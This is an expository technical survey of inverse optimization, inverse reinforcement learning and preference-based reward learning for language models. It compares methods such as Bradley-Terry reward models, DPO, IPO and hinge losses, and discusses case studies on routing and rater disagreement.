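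### Goals and irrationality

Each of these methods replaces optimality with another assumption about the demonstrator. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a demonstrator as a reward combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. An analyst sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of reward and planner can produce.

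A traveller who always takes B could be a perfect planner with weights (1, 1) on minutes and dollars, or a perverse planner with weights (−1, −1), who prefers long, expensive trips but always takes the route that is worst by those weights. The traveller could also take B out of habit, whatever the weights. Observing more trips cannot distinguish the two planners, even if the tolls change, because they choose the same route at every toll.

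Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these odd pairs, because they are about as simple as any description of the behaviour can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of a description. A realistic account of human goals and biases is probably longer, so a preference for simplicity may even count against it. The analyst has to add assumptions about what people want or how they err, because these assumptions cannot be inferred from behaviour.

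The methods rule out the perverse traveller in different ways.

| Method | Assumption in place of optimality | Why it excludes the perverse traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax models | Worse mistakes are rarer | The planner must favour better options |
| Junca and Leiva | A prior cost is roughly right | The reversed cost is far from the prior |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | Each demonstrator's shortfall has a known limit | The shortfall under the reversed reward is too large |
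| *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* | The good direction of every component is known, and some weights lead to decisions at least as good as all those observed | Negative weights are not allowed |

These methods can still be useful despite this argument. For route choice, it is safe to assume that people prefer shorter and cheaper trips, and this assumption removes the worst ambiguity. But the evidence for it must come from outside the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues' declared shortfall illustrates this dependence on outside evidence. On their scale, no demonstrator can fall short by more than 1, so declaring 1 admits every reward, while declaring 0 assumes perfect optimality. When the shortfall is unknown, they suggest starting with a loose value and tightening it while monitoring performance on validation data. Measuring that performance requires the analyst to already have some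 way to tell good behaviour from bad.

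## How much the two literatures used each other, 2000 to 2026

Researchers in operations research and AI faced the same problems, and many of their solutions look alike. Yet Chan, Mahmood and Zhu write that inverse reinforcement learning "evolved in parallel" with inverse optimization and became a separate class of methods and applications. Reference lists are a rough measure, but they suggest that operations researchers read some of the work on inverse reinforcement learning, while specialists in inverse reinforcement learning rarely cited inverse optimization.

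### Six reference lists

Two of the lists come from surveys, one by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu and the other by Arora and Doshi (2018), titled *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A third comes from the electronic companion to the Chan, Mahmood and Zhu survey. The other three come from papers that apply these methods. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, by Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), is about learning how delivery drivers order their stops. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, by Barnes and colleagues (2023), is about learning which routes travellers prefer. Daumé and colleagues apply inverse optimization to structured prediction.

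The counts below classify each entry by its title. Works on control theory, economics and inverse Markov decision processes count for neither field.

| Work | Field | Entries | Entries from the other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, survey | Inverse optimization | About 140 | 4 |
| Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, companion | Inverse optimization | 28 | 11 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues | Inverse optimization | 48 | 4 |
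| Arora and Doshi, survey | Inverse reinforcement learning | 90 | 0 |
| Barnes and colleagues | Inverse reinforcement learning | 56 | 0 |
| Daumé and colleagues | Structured prediction | 30 | 4 on inverse optimization, 0 on inverse reinforcement learning |

The main reference list of Chan, Mahmood and Zhu has four entries on inverse reinforcement learning: Russell's 1998 paper, Ng and Russell's algorithms, Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and Arora and Doshi's survey. The newest method among them dates from 2004. Maximum margin planning, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and maximum entropy appear only in the companion. The main list also includes two operations research papers on "inverse Markov decision processes", from 2010 and 2022, which address the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning under another name.

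Arora and Doshi could have cited operations research, where papers on noisy decisions had been appearing since 2011. The related field they mention is inverse optimal control, and they describe its target as a rule that maps states to actions. Kalman had posed the problem the other way round, taking the rule as given and looking for the cost function. Barnes and colleagues credit him with first proposing inverse reinforcement learning, and they also cite Rust's work in economics. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, a separate survey with almost the same title as Arora and Doshi's, also names inverse optimal control in its abstract, with apprenticeship learning as the other similar method. Specialists in inverse reinforcement learning seem to have remembered their links to control theory better than those to operations research.

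These six works are prominent ones rather than a random sample, so they may not represent the two literatures. The reference list for Arora and Doshi comes from the preprint and may differ from that of the 2021 journal version. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, because a paper can cite work only in passing or use an idea without citing its source.

### Ideas found twice

Chan, Mahmood and Zhu list some early operations research versions of ideas that also appeared in machine learning. In 2009, Lizhi Wang published a cutting-plane algorithm for inverse integer programs that adds violated conditions as it finds them. Jourdain Lamperski and Andrew Schaefer described the whole set of fitting objectives for such programs in 2015. Zahra Ghatrani and Archis Ghate treated inverse Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities in 2022. Arora and Doshi explain that Syed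 and Schapire had already covered unknown transitions in 2007 by estimating them from how often each state and action appeared in the demonstrations.

| Idea | Machine learning | Operations research |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality conditions as a linear program for the objective | Ng and Russell, 2000 | Ahuja and Orlin, 1998 |
| A margin over every alternative | Taskar and colleagues, 2003 | Daumé and colleagues, 2015 |
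| Adding violated conditions as a solver finds them | Tsochantaridis and colleagues, 2005 | Wang, 2009 |
| Updating the estimate after each decision | Ratliff and colleagues, 2006 | Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 |
| A posterior distribution over objectives | Ramachandran and Amir, 2007 | Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026 |
| Unknown transition probabilities | Syed and Schapire, 2007 | Ghatrani and Ghate, 2022 |
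| The set of all fitting objectives | Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Lamperski and Schaefer, 2015 |

Machine learning came first in five of the seven rows, by 4 to 19 years, although earlier examples may exist in either literature. Some of the later work drew on the earlier work. Daumé and colleagues, for instance, took the margin directly from structured prediction.

Vocabulary probably made the overlap harder to see, because a search for one field's terms would miss most of the other's papers.

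| Meaning | Inverse optimization | Inverse reinforcement learning | Structured prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies between observations | Context, exogenous signal | State, start or goal | Input |
| What the analyst observes | Decision, response | Demonstration, trajectory | Correct output, label |
| What the analyst estimates | Cost vector | Reward weights | Model parameters |
| Finding the best decision | Solving the forward problem | Planning, reinforcement learning | Inference, decoding |
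| All the objectives that fit | Inverse-feasible region | Feasible reward set | No common term |

### Why the fields stayed apart

Chan, Mahmood and Zhu attribute part of the split to problem size. In inverse optimization, a large set of decisions rarely fits one objective exactly, so researchers began to measure violations of the optimality conditions. Inverse reinforcement learning problems had too many conditions to write down, so researchers compared the value of the demonstrated trajectories with that of the best policy. The difference between these values is much the same quantity as the suboptimality loss, which inverse optimization researchers came to use because their data were noisy.

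Problem size is a weaker explanation for later years. The Pittsburgh taxi model had over 300,000 states in 2008, and the Google Maps model has 200 million. Arora and Doshi were therefore too pessimistic, at least about roads, when they wrote that existing methods could not reasonably handle more than a few dozen states or ten actions. Road networks are an easy case because each turn always leads to the same place and drivers have few alternatives, but operations researchers study the same networks.

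Differences in data don't explain much there either. A recorded trip, for example, is both a feasible solution to a routing problem and a trajectory through a decision process. Separate journals and conferences probably mattered more at first, but inverse optimization papers have appeared at machine learning conferences since 2017. One of them, by Ren and colleagues in 2025, presents inverse optimization as a form of supervised learning.

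The difference in aims seems more important. Operations researchers often want the objective itself. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu describe a study of cancer patients' paths in which the analysts chose costs that best separated patients who survived from those who died. They turned these costs into a score for a patient's care, and the score was associated with mortality in colon cancer even after adjustment for other patient characteristics. Another study estimated drivers' costs from traffic, then used them to calculate how much total travel time rises when each driver chooses selfishly. Abbeel and Ng wanted only a policy, which neither of these studies needed. A method that met their standard with a meaningless reward would be useless for both studies.

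### Work that crossed over

Daumé and colleagues wanted to train a program that finds the links between the words of a sentence. Without link directions, the correct answer is a spanning tree, and the program picks the tree whose links have the highest total score. After each training sentence, their method makes the smallest change to the parameters that makes the correct tree outscore every other tree by a margin. This is Ahuja and Orlin's inverse problem with the current parameters as the prior, except that it adds a margin and measures the change by squared distance.

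A ten-word sentence has 100 million possible trees, but the method needs at most 324 conditions. Adding any other link to the correct tree creates a cycle. The correct tree outscores every other tree by at least the margin if, for each added link, all the other links on its cycle score higher than it by at least the margin.

Suppose a three-word sentence has scores of 5 for link 1–2, 4 for link 2–3 and 4.5 for link 1–3. The correct tree, with links 1–2 and 2–3, scores 9, but the tree with links 1–2 and 1–3 scores 9.5. For the correct tree to beat every other tree by at least 1, both of its links must score at least 1 more than link 1–3. If the scores can change freely, the smallest change that achieves this raises link 2–3 to 4.75 and lowers link 1–3 to 3.75. The correct tree then scores 9.75 and the runner-up 8.75.

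For parsing, Daumé and colleagues trained on 1,500 English sentences and tested on 3,800. Their method found 85.1 percent of links, compared with 84.4 percent for a structured support vector machine and 82.7 percent for a structured perceptron, which has no margin. For matching words between German and English sentences, the figures were 44.0, 30.4 and 40.5 percent respectively. The parsing result is more reliable, although the gain is smaller, because the word-matching data set had only 217 sentence pairs, a fifth of them for testing.

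More recent papers borrow from online learning. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) applies a standard algorithm from that field and proves that total regret over T rounds is at most of order n log T, where n is the number of weights. The earlier bound of Besbes and colleagues was of order n⁴ log T. A second version allows for imperfect demonstrators, whose total suboptimality D adds a term of order √(Dn log T) to the bound. Sakaue and colleagues use another standard result to turn any bound on the suboptimality loss over a sequence of rounds into a bound on its expected value for new data.

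*Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) applies the suboptimality loss from inverse optimization to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller from a fixed record without new trials. The method learns a function Q(s, u) that gives the cost of action u in state s, and the controller picks the action that minimizes it. Because Q is linear in its parameters, fitting it to recorded actions is a convex problem. Fitting the original actions would copy their mistakes, so the method first uses what happened afterwards to replace them with better ones. The learned Q is therefore a tool for control and does not describe anyone's preferences. Q = 0 would fit any record, so training has to restrict the parameters to exclude it.

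### Delivery routes in the Amazon challenge

In 2021, Amazon released 6,112 routes by experienced drivers in five American metropolitan areas and asked competitors to predict how drivers would order their stops on 3,072 others. The score combines differences in the order of stops with differences in travel time, and lower is better.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues noticed that about 85 percent of consecutive stops were in the same delivery zone, so they used the augmented suboptimality loss to learn a cost for travelling between each pair of zones. Because a route either uses a link or doesn't, the margin only adds 1 to the cost of each link the driver used and subtracts 1 from the others. Training can then use an ordinary solver for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the cheapest tour through a set of places. A second solver orders the stops within the predicted sequence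 of zones.

The general version of the method scored 0.0535, which would have ranked 11th among the 48 finalists. A tailored version scored 0.0302, which would have ranked 2nd. It added penalties based on patterns in the zone codes, such as drivers' tendency to finish one group of zones before starting another. It also changed the training algorithm, so the patterns may not explain all of the improvement. With a fifth of the data, the tailored version scored 0.0334, which would still have ranked 2nd. These rankings somewhat overstate how well the method would have done in the competition, because the competitors' reports, which described similar patterns, were already public.

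Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also say that the entries using inverse reinforcement learning did poorly. One reason is that such an entry treated each route as a sequence of separate decisions, so its planner had to track the zones already visited. There are about 96 million combinations of current zone and visited zones with 23 zones, the average at the largest depot, and 2.5 trillion with 37. This is a problem with the planner, not with inverse reinforcement learning as a whole. The loss that did well is the structured hinge loss of maximum margin planning, which specialists in inverse reinforcement learning had used since 2006. The result supports using a good solver more than it supports either field's theory.

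### Margins and softmax in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues compared several methods on the same trips, recorded while people navigated with Google Maps. The full data set had 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes. They first tested the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando. The reward was a linear function of road features, a separate parameter for each road segment, a neural network, or the sum of the network and the segment parameters. The table gives the percentage of driving routes that each method predicted exactly.

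| Method | Linear | Segment parameters | Neural network | Network and segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian (action-by-action softmax) | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 50.3 |

The fastest route was right 40.3 percent of the time, and a version with hand-tuned penalties was right 42.7 percent of the time. With a linear reward, maximum margin planning was slightly less accurate than the hand-tuned version, and maximum entropy was 2.8 points more accurate than maximum margin planning. With segment parameters, the gap between these two methods shrank to 0.7 points. Switching from the linear reward to segment parameters raised the accuracy of maximum margin planning by 6.1 points, more than any change of method did.

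Barnes and colleagues introduced the *receding horizon* method, which connects the other three. It assumes that travellers choose by softmax for a set number of steps and then follow the single best path. With no softmax steps, it is maximum margin planning if the reward includes the margin. With one step it is the Bayesian model, and with no limit it is maximum entropy. The method was most accurate with ten steps, and it trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy. But with the most accurate reward model, the sum of the network and the segment parameters, it beat maximum entropy by only 0.2 points, and the significance threshold was a lenient 0.122.

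Models could also rank differently on accuracy and on probability. With maximum entropy, replacing the linear reward with segment parameters predicted more routes exactly but gave the observed routes far lower probabilities, raising the average negative log-likelihood from 4.4 to 26.7.

The worldwide model has 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It predicted 49.6 percent of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8 percent for the hand-tuned penalties. Some of the rewards it learned don't reflect drivers' preferences. On one road in Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a segment as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a higher reward for that segment, which compensated for the error. This improves the directions, but an economist who read the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers especially liked that segment.

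### What a fair comparison would need

Neither study compares the two fields' methods under equal conditions. The Google Maps tests include no baseline from operations research, although one of the methods tested, maximum margin planning, is closely related to the augmented suboptimality loss. The Amazon entries differed in their features and solvers as well as their losses. Privacy rules prevent Google from releasing its routes, but Amazon's routes and the code of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues are public.

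A fair test on the Amazon data would give every loss the same zone patterns, solver, tuning time and initial costs. Initial costs matter because starting from the distances between zones gave better scores than starting from equal costs. The test should not use the final test routes to choose a model. The softmax needs a sum over all possible tours, but Berthet and colleagues' random-noise method would approximate a similar model with the same solver.

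Accurate route predictions would not show which method recovers drivers' costs. Testing this requires simulated drivers whose costs are known. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues ran such a test with 200 customers and up to 15 vehicles, but they compared only inverse optimization algorithms, and their simulated drivers always took optimal routes. Adding the softmax to the comparison, and simulating drivers who make mistakes, would test the methods where their assumptions differ most.

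## Learning rewards for AI systems from comparisons and demonstrations, 2017 to 2026

Developers of language models also infer objectives from choices, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Usually a person, called a rater, compares two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers train a reward model to predict these choices. Paul Christiano and co-authors brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and chatbot developers later adopted it.

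### A rater's choice as a forward problem

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure in three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers. The result is the *reference policy*.
2. The reference policy writes two outputs for each prompt, a rater picks one, and developers fit a reward model to the picks. The reward model is often the same network with an added layer that outputs a single number.
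3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

| Reward learning | Inverse optimization |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Context |
| The two outputs shown to the rater | Feasible set |
| The rater's pick | Observed decision |
| Reward model | Estimated objective, with the sign reversed |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | Regularized forward problem |

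The match is inexact because a reward model has to generalize further. The analyst uses the traveller's estimated weights to predict choices among much the same routes, while a reward model trained on choices between pairs of outputs has to score anything the language model might write.

Let r(q, y) be the reward for output y to prompt q, and let g = r(q, y) − r(q, z) be the gap between two outputs. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rank players, gives the probability that a rater picks y over z as

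σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

This is the softmax with two options. Its loss also follows from the Fenchel-Young recipe. Let p be the share of times the rater picks y, and add entropy to the rater's forward problem, which is then to maximize

p r(q, y) + (1 − p) r(q, z) − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The maximum is log(exp r(q, y) + exp r(q, z)), at p = σ(g). A rater who picked y has p = 1 and a value of r(q, y). The loss is the difference,

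log(exp r(q, y) + exp r(q, z)) − r(q, y) = log(1 + exp(−g)) = −log σ(g),

which is the *logistic loss* that developers use to train reward models. Its slope in g is σ(g) − 1, the predicted share minus the observed one.

The entropy term gives the zero reward a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on every comparison. Kim and colleagues' 2024 linear program has no such term. It turns each comparison into an inequality and assumes no choice model. When raters contradict each other, minimizing violations of these inequalities can return the zero reward, so the method lets each inequality fail by a set amount. If raters also report how strongly they prefer an output, the method can require a strict gap, or margin.

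*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about raters: each output has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases has a logistic distribution. Independent Gumbel biases produce this distribution, so the model is Rust's with two options. As with the traveller, we cannot tell from the comparisons whether a bias is a mistake or a legitimate difference in taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a more general model, in which an output's reward is a distribution instead of a number, and derives Bradley-Terry as a special case.

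In reward modelling, each item appears in far fewer comparisons than in the contests the Bradley-Terry model was made for. In one public ranking of chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, whereas an output in reward modelling usually appears in only one. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each output, so the reward model has to infer scores from features that outputs share. Sun and colleagues prove that the differences between a network's rewards approach the true differences as the number of comparisons grows, provided that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward is a smooth function of known features and training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Their bound is weaker for pairs in which one output almost always wins.

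### Rewards that depend only on the prompt

If the reward is f(q), which depends only on the prompt q, then the reward gaps between outputs to the same prompt are all zero, and the reward cannot rank them. This is the trivial objective in this setting. It is also a shaping reward in a one-step decision process, where the prompt is the state, the output is the action that ends the process, and V(q) = f(q).

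A reward that consists only of f(q) fits badly when raters agree, because it predicts an even split on every pair. When f(q) is added to a useful reward, it cannot be identified from comparisons, because it cancels out of the difference between two responses' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by f(q) give the same choice probabilities. They also lead to the same policy in step 3, because the policy does not affect which prompts the language model receives.

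The term matters when comparing scores across prompts. If a reward model gives two answers to an easy question 8 and 7, and two answers to a hard question 2 and −1, the comparisons it was trained on support the gaps of 1 and 3 within each question, but not the difference in level between the questions. They therefore give no basis for a rule that accepts any answer scoring above 5. Developers often shift the rewards to average zero for each prompt, which fixes the level by convention.

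Comparisons between answers to different prompts would provide some evidence about each prompt's reward level. Sun and colleagues instead recommend them because such answers tend to differ more in quality, and raters make fewer errors when the difference is large. In their experiments with 40,000 comparisons, training on cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models than training on same-prompt pairs, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. However, existing reward models rather than people supplied the labels. A person may have no clear view on whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of tides, and a labelling model trained only on same-prompt comparisons would also have arbitrary reward levels.

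### Writing the reward through the policy

Step 3 of the standard procedure chooses a policy π to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)) over the policy's own outputs. The solution is a softmax weighted by the reference policy:

π(y|q) = π_ref(y|q) exp(r(q, y)/β) / Z(q).

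Computing Z(q) would require a sum over every possible output. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(q, y) = β log(π(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)) + β log Z(q).

Economists rearranged the soft Bellman equations in the same way, with V(s) where β log Z(q) stands here. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the gap, and g = βh, where

h = log(π(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)) − log(π(z|q)/π_ref(z|q)).

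The quantity h is the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of y over z. Substituting βh for g in the logistic loss gives log(1 + exp(−βh)), the loss of *direct preference optimization* (DPO). The same ambiguity that makes a reward hard to interpret lets developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

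Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce outputs y and z, and raters prefer y 80 percent of the time. The fitted reward gap is then log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the policy favors y by 4 to 1, the same odds as the raters'. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the model almost never produces z, even though raters preferred it 20 percent of the time.

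Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, small by later standards. The main alternative was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a learned reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. On a task with a known reward, writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at each distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. That advantage must come from easier optimization, because no learned reward can be more accurate than the true one.

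### When one output always wins

If raters always pick y over z, the fitted reward gap between them is infinite, like the softmax estimate for a traveller who always takes B. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO's optimal policy then gives z a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty meant to keep the model close to the reference policy therefore has no effect here.

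Raters can agree on every comparison in a dataset even when the wider population is divided. If 80 percent of people prefer y to an alternative, three randomly chosen raters will all pick y about half the time. With one rater per pair, the observed share preferring y is always 0 or 1. A separate reward model offers some protection because developers regularize it and it rarely fits the data completely, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

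A hinge loss removes the incentive to widen the gap forever. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, train the language model with

max(0, δ − log π(y|q) + log π(z|q)) − λ log π(y₀|q),

where y is the preferred output, y₀ is a good example answer and δ is the margin. The hinge term is zero once y is exp(δ) times as probable as z. A version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses DPO's ratios instead, max(0, δ − βh).

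*Identity preference optimization* (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the role of β. The target comes from counting each comparison in both orders, with a target of 1/τ when the winner comes first and 0 when it comes second. The value of h that best fits both is halfway between. Up to scale, the loss for each order is the quadratic Fenchel-Young loss without the limits that keep a share between 0 and 1. IPO therefore penalizes a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow.

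The reference policy gives two outputs equal probability, and the table shows the policy's probability for the one that always wins. For the hinge loss, which uses ratios and δ = 1, training stops as soon as the loss reaches zero.

| Loss | Value of h at the end | Penalty strength 0.1 | Strength 1 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hinge | 1/β | Over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |
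| Squared (IPO) | 1/(2τ) | 99.3% | 62% | 51% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training policies over three outputs for 18,000 steps. When one output beat both others, training with DPO always led to a policy that chose it, at every penalty strength tested, while training with IPO kept the policy near the reference when the penalty was strong. The mathematics therefore describes training in a tiny problem, but the paper did not test language models, which developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum.

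Because IPO aims for a finite gap, it may not correct a reference policy that strongly favours the worse output. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss and still rank such a pair wrongly. If the reference policy makes the worse output z 100 times as probable as the better output y, and τ is 0.5, the target is h = 1, which only reduces the odds in favour of z to 37 to 1. With this reference policy, y becomes more probable than z at the target only if τ is below 0.11. Zhao and colleagues' hinge loss avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities themselves instead of their ratios to the reference policy.

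None of the pairwise terms controls outputs that raters never compared. If the data contain only two of three possible outputs, IPO determines the odds between those two but does not constrain the third, which could take most of the probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the minimizers of IPO's loss can include policies infinitely far from the reference policy in KL divergence. In a milder symptom, DPO training can make the preferred output less probable, as long as the other output's probability falls faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests switching to a loss with an absolute likelihood term when this happens. The second term of Zhao and colleagues' loss is such a term.

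Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They measured how often a separate ranking model scored these summaries above human-written ones.

| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| More fine-tuning, on outputs that raters preferred | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| More fine-tuning, on the best of eight outputs | 65.4% | 28.3 |
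| Hinge loss, on raters' comparisons | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| Hinge loss, on the model's own outputs | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The second and fourth rows use the same human judgments, so most of the improvement between them comes from also learning from the losing outputs. The last row overstates the method's advantage because the judge also labelled its training pairs, but people preferred the method too. Given four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the one from the hinge method 73 percent of the time and the human-written one 13 percent. Longer summaries explain part of this preference. People also preferred the hinge method to a PPO model with 6 billion parameters, by 66 percent to 34, but with length held constant the two were similar. When training used raters' comparisons directly, summaries kept getting longer, and Zhao and colleagues had to pick an earlier version of the model. Using a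 margin for each pair did not prevent this.

### Random errors and the order of rewards

Raters often disagree. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, two people comparing the same DPO and PPO summaries agreed only 65 percent of the time.

Random errors do limited damage when data are plentiful. If one label in five is flipped at random, an output that should win 80 percent of comparisons wins 68 percent, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The outputs stay in the same order, but the smaller gaps affect the policy in the same way as a larger β.

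Sun and colleagues argue that a learned reward only needs to rank outputs correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best output. They propose a simpler method that trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from each output alone, whether it won its comparison, and uses the classifier's score as the reward. They compared this method with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, on six language models and two sets of prompts, with label error rates from 5 to 38 percent. In each run, they measured the quality of the output with the highest learned reward among 500 candidates. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better at higher error rates.

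The argument holds for picking the best of several candidates, which is what the experiments measured, but not for step 3 of the standard procedure. If three outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy with β = 1 produces the third output 67 percent of the time. Changing the rewards to 0, 1 and 10 raises that to more than 99.9 percent, although the order is the same. A developer also can't judge from the correct order alone whether a small chance of a terrible answer outweighs a likely small improvement.

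### Raters who disagree for lasting reasons

Some disagreement between raters reflects a stable difference between them that is missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a difference *hidden context*. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which harms the few students who need it most.

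Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another output. The main step is mean matching. Leaving out a small regularization term, the loss is lowest when

Σ P(a beats b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b))

for every output a, where both sums run over the other outputs b. The right side grows with r(a), so outputs that win more often get higher rewards. This assumes that the reward can take any value for each output and that all pairs are equally common in the data. Random label flips preserve the order because they shrink all Borda counts towards one half by the same proportion. A classifier that predicts whether an output won estimates the Borda count directly, so with enough data it should agree with Bradley-Terry on the order.

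The Borda count ignores how much is at stake for each rater, so it would favour the bridge that is usually faster but slower on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on numerical ratings would instead converge to the average utility.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same ranking rule and works through an example with three equally common types of rater.

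| Summary | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Type C's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others 50.3 percent of the time, so it has the highest Borda count. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three equally often, the best policy for the average reward writes a medium summary 2 percent of the time, while a policy trained with DPO writes one 36 percent of the time.

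The Borda count also depends on which outputs raters happen to compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one output's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. In a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A modest change in the mix of alternatives changed the Borda winner.

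IPO does not solve this problem, because its objective is the Borda count minus the penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report a test with four outputs in which IPO and DPO selected different ones. IPO selected an output that beat each of the others 75 percent of the time, while DPO selected one that beat a single rival 99 percent of the time and lost to the other two 75 percent of the time. But if all pairs are equally common, the Borda theorem implies that an exact DPO fit would also rank IPO's choice higher, so the difference probably came from sampling or incomplete training.

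Shirali and colleagues argue that developers should maximize the average reward across types. Choices determine each type's reward only up to an added constant, and only a weighted sum of the rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off type, for example, would depend on them. This is a good argument against the alternatives, but the average gives more weight to people who choose consistently, because their estimated rewards are larger.

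The average also cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. If developers know which pairs of labels came from the same rater, they can estimate how much raters vary and partly correct DPO. If every type of rater labels every comparison, a consistent loss exists, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can use the rest. Training a separate reward model for each type would use all the data but require more training and storage.

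Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of scores for each output. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context. On data that mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each comparison used. Penalizing outputs with uncertain scores greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred answers that complied with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

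### When the choice model is wrong

Suppose all raters share one reward, and their errors depend only on the difference in reward between two outputs. If raters choose the better output more often as that difference grows, better outputs have higher Borda counts, and the exact error rates matter little for the ranking. They do matter when raters have different rewards. Shirali and colleagues show that making every rater noisier by the same factor can then reverse DPO's ranking, even though no rater's reward has changed.

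Systematic errors are worse, because the reward model learns them as preferences. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked only which summary was better, preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. A reward model trained on those judgments would favour length, just as the analyst mistook the traveller's false belief about route B for a low value of time.

Kim and colleagues' linear program does not assume an error curve for the raters. In simulations where raters always picked the better trajectory, the program's error fell faster with more data than that of a cautious form of maximum likelihood based on Bradley-Terry. Such error-free choices suit a method built on inequalities, so the simulations do not test how it handles noise.

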